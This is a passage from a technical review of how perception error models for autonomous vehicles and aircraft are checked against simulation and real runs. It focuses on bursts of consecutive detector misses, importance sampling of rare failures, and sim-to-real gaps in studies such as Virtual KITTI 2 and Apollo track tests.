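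This protection can disappear as the data grow. Suppose a narrow bin has 4,300 frames and a 5% miss rate that hardly changes within the bin. The 95% interval for the miss rate is roughly 4.4% to 5.7%, and its upper end gives a probability of about $10^{-10}$ for eight straight misses. The hidden-state model in the worked example has the same miss rate but gives a probability of 0.0044. More data would only narrow the interval further.

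The failure of the point-estimate model isn't evidence of memory either. In the synthetic test, models without widening also missed the true value with moderate and wide bins, even though the detector had no memory. In CARLA, the point-estimate model failed even with narrow bins, but sampling error could account for that, since adding ordinary confidence intervals was enough to fix the failure there.

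The effect of memory is also hard to detect at a collision rate of 66%. Because this controller brakes only in frames with a detection, the outcome depends largely on how many detections the car gets in time. Clustering the errors increases the spread of this number without changing its average. Suppose the number follows a normal distribution and clustering doubles its standard deviation. A collision probability of 66% under independent errors would then fall to 58%, a shift about as large as the full width of the reference's confidence interval. If independent errors gave a collision probability of 0.1%, the same doubling would raise it to 6%. Starting the car further away or at a lower speed would make collisions rarer and the effect of memory easier to see.

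The binomial intervals also treat successive images as independent. The constant-speed runs produced 362 images each. If they covered the full 210 metres, a 5-metre bin contains about 4,300 images from only 500 separate approaches. At a detection rate of 50%, the usual 95% interval is plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. If all the images from one approach to a bin had the same outcome, the effective sample size would be 500 and the interval would be plus or minus 4.4 points. The 95% confidence guarantee would then be too strong, even for the average detection rate in a bin.

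The change of speed also affects how many frames a burst lasts. At 6 metres a second, successive images are about 0.6 metres apart. At 20 metres a second and the same frame rate, they are nearly 2 metres apart. A reflection that hides the obstacle along 6 metres of road would therefore cause a burst of about ten misses in the slow runs and three in the fast ones, although the detection rate at each distance would be the same. A chain or hidden-state model fitted frame by frame to the slow runs would overestimate the length of such bursts in the fast runs. A cause that lasts for a fixed time, as a passing cloud might, affects the same number of frames at both speeds.

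Cleaveland and colleagues did not fit a model with memory. They used a single obstacle, so their data can't show whether misses persist because some cars are harder to see than others. Logs from their two sets of runs would still allow a test for the other kinds of memory, since both sets contain successive images from the same approach.

### A surrogate and a real detector in one simulator

The 2021 experiments by Sadeghi and colleagues compare hybrid runs with reference runs and use no model checker, so the grid is not a source of error. For the scenario where a lane change reveals a parked car, the table adds two sources of detections and the average distance between the car's position in each run and its position with the actual detector.

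| Source of detections | Strongest braking, share of maximum | Time | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual lidar detector | 100% | 13.5 s | 0 m |
| Neural surrogate | 100% | 13.5 s | 0.4 m |
| Logistic model of misses | 52% | 15.8 s | 1.6 m |
| Position and velocity noise, no misses | 38% | 19.0 s | 4.9 m |
| Perfect perception | 9% | 19.9 s | 4.9 m |

In the fourth row, noise without misses left the car's path almost the same as with perfect perception, so misses probably account for most of the detector's effect. The logistic model leaves out position errors, but these results suggest that its weaker braking is more likely due to its misses.

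The surrogate did well even though it treats each frame separately, while the real detector's output passed through a Kalman filter, which carries information from frame to frame. Either that memory made little difference here, or distance and occlusion explained most of the persistence between frames. A single scenario isn't enough to tell which, or to estimate a failure probability.

Sadeghi and colleagues also found that error distributions poorly predict the planner's behaviour. Plots of position and velocity errors on the training data looked similar across the models, but the planner behaved visibly differently with each model.

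On the CARLA leaderboard, the surrogate nearly matched the detector's number of collisions but not the time between them, so the similar collision counts are weak evidence that the surrogate reproduces the detector's effect on driving. The closed-loop comparison may also have included routes from the surrogate's training data. The surrogate trained on scenarios 0 to 58, and the collisions illustrated in the paper's appendix come from routes 1 and 2, which would be in that range if routes and scenarios share the same numbering.

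### Taxiing aircraft with no simulated reference

Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) computed failure probabilities for TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway, but did not compare them with simulation results. They left validation through hardware simulation to future work. They computed confidence intervals for the probabilities, but this was practical for only four time steps, whereas the point estimates covered 30.

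The published model is small enough to show where memory could matter. It divides the taxiway into five lanes, each about 3.2 metres wide, and the aircraft's heading into three ranges. From the centre line, one right turn moves the aircraft a lane to the right and leaves it pointing right, and a second violates the heading limit. With the published error rates, the network's mistakes cause the first turn with a probability of 27% and the second with a probability of 3.7%, so the aircraft violates the limit this way in 1.0% of cases. If the cause of the first mistake, such as a shadow across the centre line, persisted into the next image and gave a second right turn a 50% chance, the probability of this violation would be 13%.

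The calculation also depends on the dynamics. A real aircraft wouldn't move 3.2 metres sideways and change its heading range in every control step, so a mismatch with a simulator could come from the grid as easily as from the perception model. The first test to try would be running the simulator with a fixed sequence of turns.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses separate error models for bright and dark conditions. TaxiNet estimates the heading range correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. The table shows the computed probability of failure over two 20-step stretches, given at least a 90% probability that the aircraft starts centred and straight.

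| Lighting | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model redraws the lighting at every step, so comparing it with the other rows shows the effect of a persistent condition. If both papers used the same images, the 2023 paper's overall heading accuracy of 70% implies that about 43% of them are bright. If the lighting stayed constant during each taxi run and 43% of runs were bright, the average of the first and fourth rows would be about 33%, close to the pooled 31%. Persistence hardly changes the average here because failures are common. Persistence would matter much more at an airport that operates only at night, where the pooled figure is far too low.

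This analysis has no simulated reference either, and its authors warn that the computed probabilities come from high-level abstractions. Their second case study, in which a model race car follows a track using simulated lidar, would be easier to check. The computed failure probability is 34% for four left turns in a row but 7% for four right turns. Because the lidar data are already simulated, an engineer could run the network in closed loop on the same tracks and count the failures.

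### Scene-level fidelity in EMPERROR

A more detailed error model doesn't necessarily have memory. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative neural network to imitate camera-based detectors. The network receives the true objects and a map of the scene and produces a random set of detections. It considers all the objects together, so it can reproduce errors that affect several cars at once, duplicate detections of one car, and phantom objects. Per-object models, such as the surrogate of Sadeghi and colleagues, leave these errors out.

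The EMPERROR paper checks fidelity by comparing the error model with the detector on precision and on errors in position, orientation and velocity. On the position measure, a basic Gaussian model differed from the DETR3D detector by 0.479, and a small neural network that takes each object's state into account differed by 0.116. According to its abstract, EMPERROR imitates modern detectors more faithfully than earlier models.

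None of these four measures tests the timing of errors, since shuffling the frames would leave them all unchanged. The model's inputs also don't include earlier detections or misses. If low sun hides three cars for a second, EMPERROR can represent the three simultaneous misses in one frame, but nothing in its design makes it likely to miss the same cars in the next.

Hanselmann and colleagues also searched for plausible errors that would make a learned planner collide, and the errors they found raised its collision rate by up to 85%. Like the result of the earlier adversarial search in CARLA, this figure doesn't estimate how often the real detector would cause a collision, so it can't be used to test a model checker's probability.

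### Sampling rare failures

Ordinary simulation becomes impractical when failures are rare. If perception misses 5% of frames independently and a collision requires eight consecutive misses, an engineer would need to simulate about 26 billion approaches to expect one collision. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) address this problem in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models* by combining an error model with importance sampling. They test the method on an automatic braking system with a camera detector.

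Importance sampling makes errors more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for the change. The engineer draws outcomes from a distribution $Q$ with more misses than the error model $P$. Each failed run then gets a weight equal to its probability under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\prod_t\frac{P(x_t\mid s_t)}{Q(x_t\mid s_t)},$$

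where $x_t$ is the outcome in frame $t$ of run $i$ and $s_t$ is the vehicle's state. If $Q$ has a miss rate of 60%, eight straight misses occur in 1.7% of runs, each with a weight of $(0.05/0.6)^8\approx2.3\times10^{-9}$. Multiplying the two gives the correct $3.9\times10^{-11}$. With 10,000 runs, the engineer would see about 170 failures and could estimate the probability to within about 15%, at 95% confidence.

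An adaptive method also learns where extra misses are most useful. It simulates a batch of runs, gives more weight to those that came closest to failure, adjusts $Q$ to produce similar runs more often, and repeats. Because $Q$ depends on the state, it can concentrate the misses at distances where they delay braking and leave the other frames almost unchanged. But if collisions can happen in two ways and $Q$ adapts to only one, most batches will contain no examples of the other, and the estimate will usually be too low.

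Even efficient sampling estimates the failure probability of the error model, not that of the real detector. In the example above, the answer would be close to $3.9\times10^{-11}$ even if the real detector behaved like the hidden-state model, whose probability is 0.0044. The narrow confidence interval would reflect only the number of simulated runs. The method works equally well with a hidden-state model if the weights also include the ratio of the switching probabilities. The engineer could then make bad spells more frequent without changing how long they last, and see how often they lead to a collision.

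## Comparison with real runs and changed conditions

Real runs involve the actual camera, network, brakes and weather. But they are expensive and failures are rare, so a campaign of real runs usually provides little information about the failure probability.

### Clean runs needed to support a failure probability

If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

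$$p_{95}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Supporting a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the total rises to about 47,000.

Track tests are far too slow for this. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a campaign in which about eight people spent half a day setting up one pedestrian scenario and another half-day on around 25 runs. At that pace, 30,000 runs would take 600 working days.

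The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but runs on the same day share the same sun and road surface. Suppose an engineer spreads 30,000 runs over 100 days, and on one day in 200 the light makes every run fail. The long-run failure probability is then 0.5%, fifty times the limit. Yet the engineer has a 61% chance of missing such a day and recording no failures.

### What 25 runs can test

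Small campaigns can test the quantities that lead to a failure. If the detector behaves like the hidden-state model in the worked example, a ten-second approach at ten frames a second contains about two bursts, so 25 runs give about 50 bursts. By the earlier sample-size estimates, 50 bursts are roughly enough to distinguish the hidden-state model from the observed chain by their one-frame bursts, but distinguishing them by their long bursts would take about 120 runs.

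Every run also gives a reaction time, measured from when the obstacle becomes visible to the first braking command. If reaction times have a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, 25 runs determine the average to within about 0.17 seconds. An error model that makes the car brake half a second too early on average would fail this test.

Minimum distances are just as easy to collect, but estimating failure probability by extrapolating from them is risky. Suppose the car stops 8 metres from the obstacle on average, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and a distance below 2 metres counts as a failure. A normal distribution gives a failure probability of 0.13%. If one run in 200 contains a burst long enough to cause a collision, the true probability is at least 0.5%, but there is an 88% chance that a sample of 25 runs includes no such burst.

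### Replay and closed loop

In replay, or open-loop testing, engineers feed recorded images from a real run to a new version of the detector. This shows which frames the new detector misses on the recorded path, and the controller can calculate when it would have braked. But braking can't change the later images because they were already recorded.

Rendering new images removes this restriction. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) tests driving systems in closed loop with photorealistic images, and it treats replay and closed-loop driving separately when measuring the gap between simulation and reality. For replay, it cites earlier evidence that object detectors perform almost equally well on rendered and real images. Rendered images can be compared with real ones only along the recorded path, so a small gap in replay doesn't establish that the gap stays small when the car swerves off that path.

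### States that the log never contains

A detector's average miss rate depends on which situations the vehicle gets into. If $m(s)$ is the miss rate in state $s$ (distance, speed and viewing angle, say), the averages in the log and in closed loop are

$$m_{\text{log}}=\sum_s d_{\text{log}}(s)\,m(s),\qquad m_{\text{loop}}=\sum_s d_{\text{loop}}(s)\,m(s),$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of frames spent in each state. Held-out drives share $d_{\text{log}}$ with the fitting drives, so they can't reveal an error in $m(s)$ for a state that neither set contains.

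For example, suppose the human drivers in a log always stop behind parked cars, while the automated controller swerves around them. The detector misses a parked car in 5% of frames when viewing it from behind, as in the worked example, but in 40% when viewing it from the side, where 80% of misses are followed by another. A hidden-state model fitted to the log passes every held-out test and gives a probability of 0.44% for eight straight misses. During the swerve, the true probability is $0.4\times0.8^7\approx8.4\%$, nineteen times as high. The engineer can look for such gaps by recording which states the closed-loop runs visit and counting the held-out frames in each.

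*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) notes that data collected with one controller have a different distribution from the data a new controller will encounter, and that any statistical bound has to allow for this. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) derives error limits for vision-based aircraft landing and likewise acknowledges that its contracts make sense only if the distribution used to build them still applies in deployment.

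A small change to a planner can change which states a robot visits and how often its perception fails. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) calibrates a robot's perception on sampled states and then lets a planner choose the path. When the researchers changed one weight in the planner's cost function from 1 to 10, the misdetection rate under a standard calibration method rose from 54% to 64%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the visited states differ from the calibration states, rose from 2.09 to 2.72. Collisions fell from 14% to 2%, though a reader looking only at the perception figures would have expected them to rise. The paper's own method allows for a shift in the visited states, and its misdetection rate rose only from 0% to 2%.

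Safety estimates that combine separate datasets have the same weakness. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) multiply a rate of severe misses by the probability of being in a dangerous situation. They take the situations from human drivers on German motorways and warn that an automated vehicle may get into more or fewer of them. The misses come from running PointPillars on 1.4 hours of the Lyft driving dataset, where it made three misses lasting 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as a new situation, they estimate 25 minutes between severe collisions. Counting each miss once would give about 2.4 hours, but with only three misses the 95% interval runs from about 50 minutes to 12 hours. They acknowledge that ignoring the duration of errors is a limitation and plan to include it in the model.

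Researchers can also fit an error model to real recordings and then use it in a simulator. In their 2023 search for adversarial errors, Sadeghi and colleagues tuned their driving system with a model fitted to a real detector's output on nuScenes. They fitted the model on the first 90% of the validation scenes, tested it on the rest, and found that it reproduced the errors reasonably well. Humans drove in all of those scenes, but the model supplied errors to automated planners in CARLA, so the test covers the recorded situations better than the simulated ones.

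### The simulator as a model under test

In the CARLA braking study of Cleaveland and colleagues, the reference runs were simulated. Whether such a reference is right depends on how perception on rendered scenes compares with perception on natural ones, and on how the controller's actions affect the simulated vehicle compared with the real one. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022), a survey, repeats both questions from earlier work. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. One added that a network can behave differently after it is converted and optimised for the vehicle's computer, so error bursts may change even if the images are perfect.

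The closest published comparison of misses over time uses copies of real videos. In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) rebuilt five KITTI recordings in a game engine. They placed the cars at their measured positions but added the trees, buildings and sunlight by hand. In *Virtual KITTI 2*, Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020) improved the rendering and ran the same detector and tracker on the real videos and the copies. They report the share of cars the tracker found, and so the share it missed, as well as how often it lost a car and found it again.

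| Recording | Interruptions, real | Interruptions, copy | Missed, real | Missed, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded city | 44 | 40 | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| City road and junction | 7 | 9 | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| Standing at a junction | 3 | 4 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Forest road | 4 | 17 | 1.0% | 7.3% |
| Motorway | 69 | 51 | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| Average | 25 | 24 | 3.4% | 7.1% |

The average number of interruptions is almost the same only because the differences cancel out. On the forest road, the copy has four times as many interruptions as the real recording. If interruptions were independent and equally frequent in both, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. The copy also has seven times as many missed cars, which suggests that its interruptions lasted longer, although misses at the start or end of a track don't count as interruptions. The real recording has difficult shadows, so the hand-placed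 trees and sunlight in the copy may explain the gap. Differences between human and automatic labels could also contribute.

Cabon and colleagues conclude that the gap is small because the overall tracking score, MOTA, was 91.5 on the real videos and 91.2 on the copies. The tracker missed twice as many cars in the copies, but it also reported fewer false ones, so the scores were close. The team also looked for tracker settings that gave high and similar scores on both videos of each pair, which favoured agreement. The extra misses matter more than the similar scores for a controller that fails after a long burst.

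The number of interruptions can even fall when detection gets much worse. When the team added fog to the copies, the share of cars found fell by 73 percentage points, but interruptions also fell, from 24 to about two, because a tracker can only lose cars it has found. Comparing bursts therefore requires their lengths, including those for cars missed throughout.

The measured effect of rain depends heavily on how it is rendered. Simulated rain lowered the tracking score by 29.8 points in the first version of the dataset and 16.5 in the second, with the same detector and the same car movements. The two versions render rain differently, and neither provides a real recording of the same street in rain for comparison.

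*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) included a limited set of real tests alongside more than 10,000 simulated scenarios. The real vehicle's perception degraded as expected from the simulation. But these tests also supplied data for calibrating the simulated environment, so they are weaker evidence than runs kept out of calibration would be.

### A paired test on a track and in simulation

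A paired test runs one scenario on a track and in a simulated copy of the track:

1. Repeat the scenario on the track, and record the sensor data, the detections and the true positions of the car and the obstacle.
2. Enter the measured positions and timing into the simulator, because the planned ones are never exactly what happened.
3. Move the simulated car along the recorded path and compare its bursts with the real ones.
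4. Let the controller drive the simulated car, and compare first braking, minimum distance and outcome.

In step 3 the car is at the same distance and speed on the track and in the simulator, so a difference in bursts comes from the images or the computer rather than the driving. Step 4 adds the controller and the vehicle's motion, and tests whether the car's behaviour matches in the two settings, which is how Piazzoni and colleagues define validity. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the engineer can shuffle the labels "track" and "simulator" among whole runs several thousand times and count how often the shuffled runs differ by at least as much.

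Fremont and colleagues did much of this with a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy started to cross, paused and then continued. They simulated 1,294 variations and chose seven to repeat on the track. In 2% of the simulations, the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's.

| Test, by simulated result | Minimum distance, simulation | Minimum distance, track runs |
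|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 (collision), 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 m |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 m |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m |

Five of the eight runs of tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, compared with one of the other 15 runs. The simulator was therefore useful for finding dangerous tests, which was the team's aim, but the runs don't give a failure probability. With only eight runs in the first group, the 95% interval for its proportion is 24% to 91%. Weighting the two proportions by the shares of unsafe and safe tests in simulation (2% and 98%) gives 7.8%, but more than four-fifths of that comes from a single run, the near miss in the third marginal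 test. The marginal tests were also close to unsafe ones, so they don't represent the safe 98%.

For four track runs, the team entered the measured timing into the simulator and repeated each simulation five times. They compared paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest deviation in position or time. The distance was 5 to 11 between the track and the simulator but only 1 to 4 between repeated simulations, so randomness in the software explains only part of the gap. Other possible causes include a sparser lidar point cloud in simulation, which could directly affect misses.

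The collision followed a burst of misses in which Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least one second. The team attributed the other five unsafe runs to planning (four) and prediction (one), and no model of misses would have predicted those. The paper doesn't report how long misses lasted in the other runs or in the matching simulations, so it is unclear whether a one-second burst was typical on the track or absent from the simulator. The team put its data and videos of Apollo's perception output online, so it may still be possible to count such bursts.

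*Mind the Gap!* (2021) also pairs virtual and physical self-driving cars, and examines whether failures in simulation match those in the real world. It lists steering angle, distance from the intended path and the network's uncertainty as measurements for predicting failures. A search found no paired study that reports burst lengths or autocorrelation in both simulation and the real world. The closest match is the interruption counts in *Virtual KITTI 2*, which come from replay.

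### A guarantee that weakens as conditions change

*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that several earlier verification methods ignore the shift between their model of the sensor and real data. Peper and colleagues address such a shift with the interval models described in the first section. If the lowest safety probability that the original intervals allow is $1-\beta$, and the rates in the new environment lie inside those intervals with probability $1-\gamma$, then with confidence $1-\gamma$ the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least $1-\beta$.

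The confidence $1-\gamma$ comes from a Bayesian update. For each state, every set of output probabilities starts equally likely, and each new observation adds one to the count for its output. The method draws random sets from the updated distribution and records the share that fall inside the intervals. If conditions change, this share falls while $\beta$ stays the same. A confidence of zero therefore means that the old guarantee no longer applies, but it doesn't give a new failure probability.

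In the first case study, a simulated agent moves towards a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. The computed lower bound on the probability of safety ranged from 69% to 84% across ten starting points. Four validation sets from the original environment gave confidences of 0.65 to 0.78, and ten from environments with a constant error added to the estimates all gave zero. But the added errors were large. They were at least 2.45 units, when the agent had to get within 2 units of the waypoint, and its success rate fell from 100% to 50% or less. The team left out smaller shifts, for which an engineer would most need the method, because it couldn't be certain whether they lay outside the model.

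The second case study is the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from noisy images. The safety bound was 99.9% from two states in which the car was already moving fast towards the goal. Both case studies were run only in simulation.

The guarantee requires all the states to lie inside their intervals at once. Each state is updated separately, so the probability of this is the product of their confidences, and 100 states at 0.99 each would give only 0.37. The experiments report the median confidence instead, because states with little data would dominate the product. Up to half of the states can fall below the median, and these may include the rarely visited ones that a swerving car enters.

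The models also have no memory, and the update uses only counts, so shuffling the outputs among all visits to a state would leave the confidence unchanged. If the new environment had the same miss rate but much longer bursts, the method would not detect the change. An observed chain would fit the framework if the state included the previous outcome, but this would double the number of states and leave less data for each. A hidden state wouldn't fit without further work, because the data don't show which visits to count.

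### Carrying component differences through to the whole system

*Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (Reeb, Patel and colleagues, 2022) addresses systems whose parts have each been measured but which have never run as a whole. Given a simulation of the whole system, the method bounds how much higher the real failure probability could be than the simulated one.

It works through the components in order. Let $q$ be a distribution of signals in the simulation, $p$ the unknown real one, and $D$ a measure of the distance between them, usually the maximum mean discrepancy. Given a limit on the distance between a component's real and simulated inputs, the limit for its outputs is the worst case:

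$$B_{\text{out}}=\max_p D(p_{\text{out}},q_{\text{out}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(p_{\text{in}},q_{\text{in}})\le B_{\text{in}}.$$

The candidates for $p$ are reweighted versions of the input–output pairs measured on the real component. Each component's output limit becomes the next component's input limit. Finally, the method finds the highest failure probability among all output distributions within the last limit.

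The team tested the method on eight engineering benchmark problems and ran every configuration 40 times. Each problem has a true failure probability of 1%, so a bound below 1% is wrong. The table compares the method with a 95% confidence bound based on simulated failures alone, and with a safety margin based on a second, independently fitted model.

| Simulation | Reeb and colleagues, wrong bounds | Simulated failures only | Second model |
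|---|---|---|---|
| Exact components, correct inputs | 5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Inexact components, correct inputs | 0% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Exact components, biased inputs | 0% | 67.5% | 70% |
| Inexact components, biased inputs | 0% | 67.5% | 75% |

Biased inputs did far more damage than inexact components. A controller that visits states missing from the log creates this kind of bias, and a confidence interval on simulated runs doesn't account for it.

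The method's bounds are loose. With both faults present, the true value was 1%, but the average bounds for the five problems with several components ranged from 14% to 90%. Reeb and colleagues say these values are larger than safety applications would usually require, and suggest using the method as a check before expensive real tests.

The proof of the bound requires measurements that cover every input each component can receive. If a component is random, as a detector is from the engineer's point of view, the proof also requires the full distribution of outputs at each measured input, whereas the practical version uses one sample. The grid of possible final outputs must cover those that occur, and the team also assumes that outputs become steadily less likely beyond the failure threshold. The inputs to the whole system must be drawn independently.

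The published method doesn't cover a braking car, because signals pass through the components once, with no feedback and no change over time. An engineer could unroll the loop by treating perception, controller and vehicle in each frame as separate components, giving 150 components for a five-second approach at ten frames a second. The worst-case allowances would probably add up to a bound too loose to be useful. The engineer would also have to measure any glare that lasts several frames and pass it from each frame's detector to the next as a signal. The authors suggest replacing single values with summaries of whole time series, and leave systems with feedback to future work. A whole sequence of detections and misses could then be one signal, but the bound would reflect burst length only if $D$ were sensitive to it.
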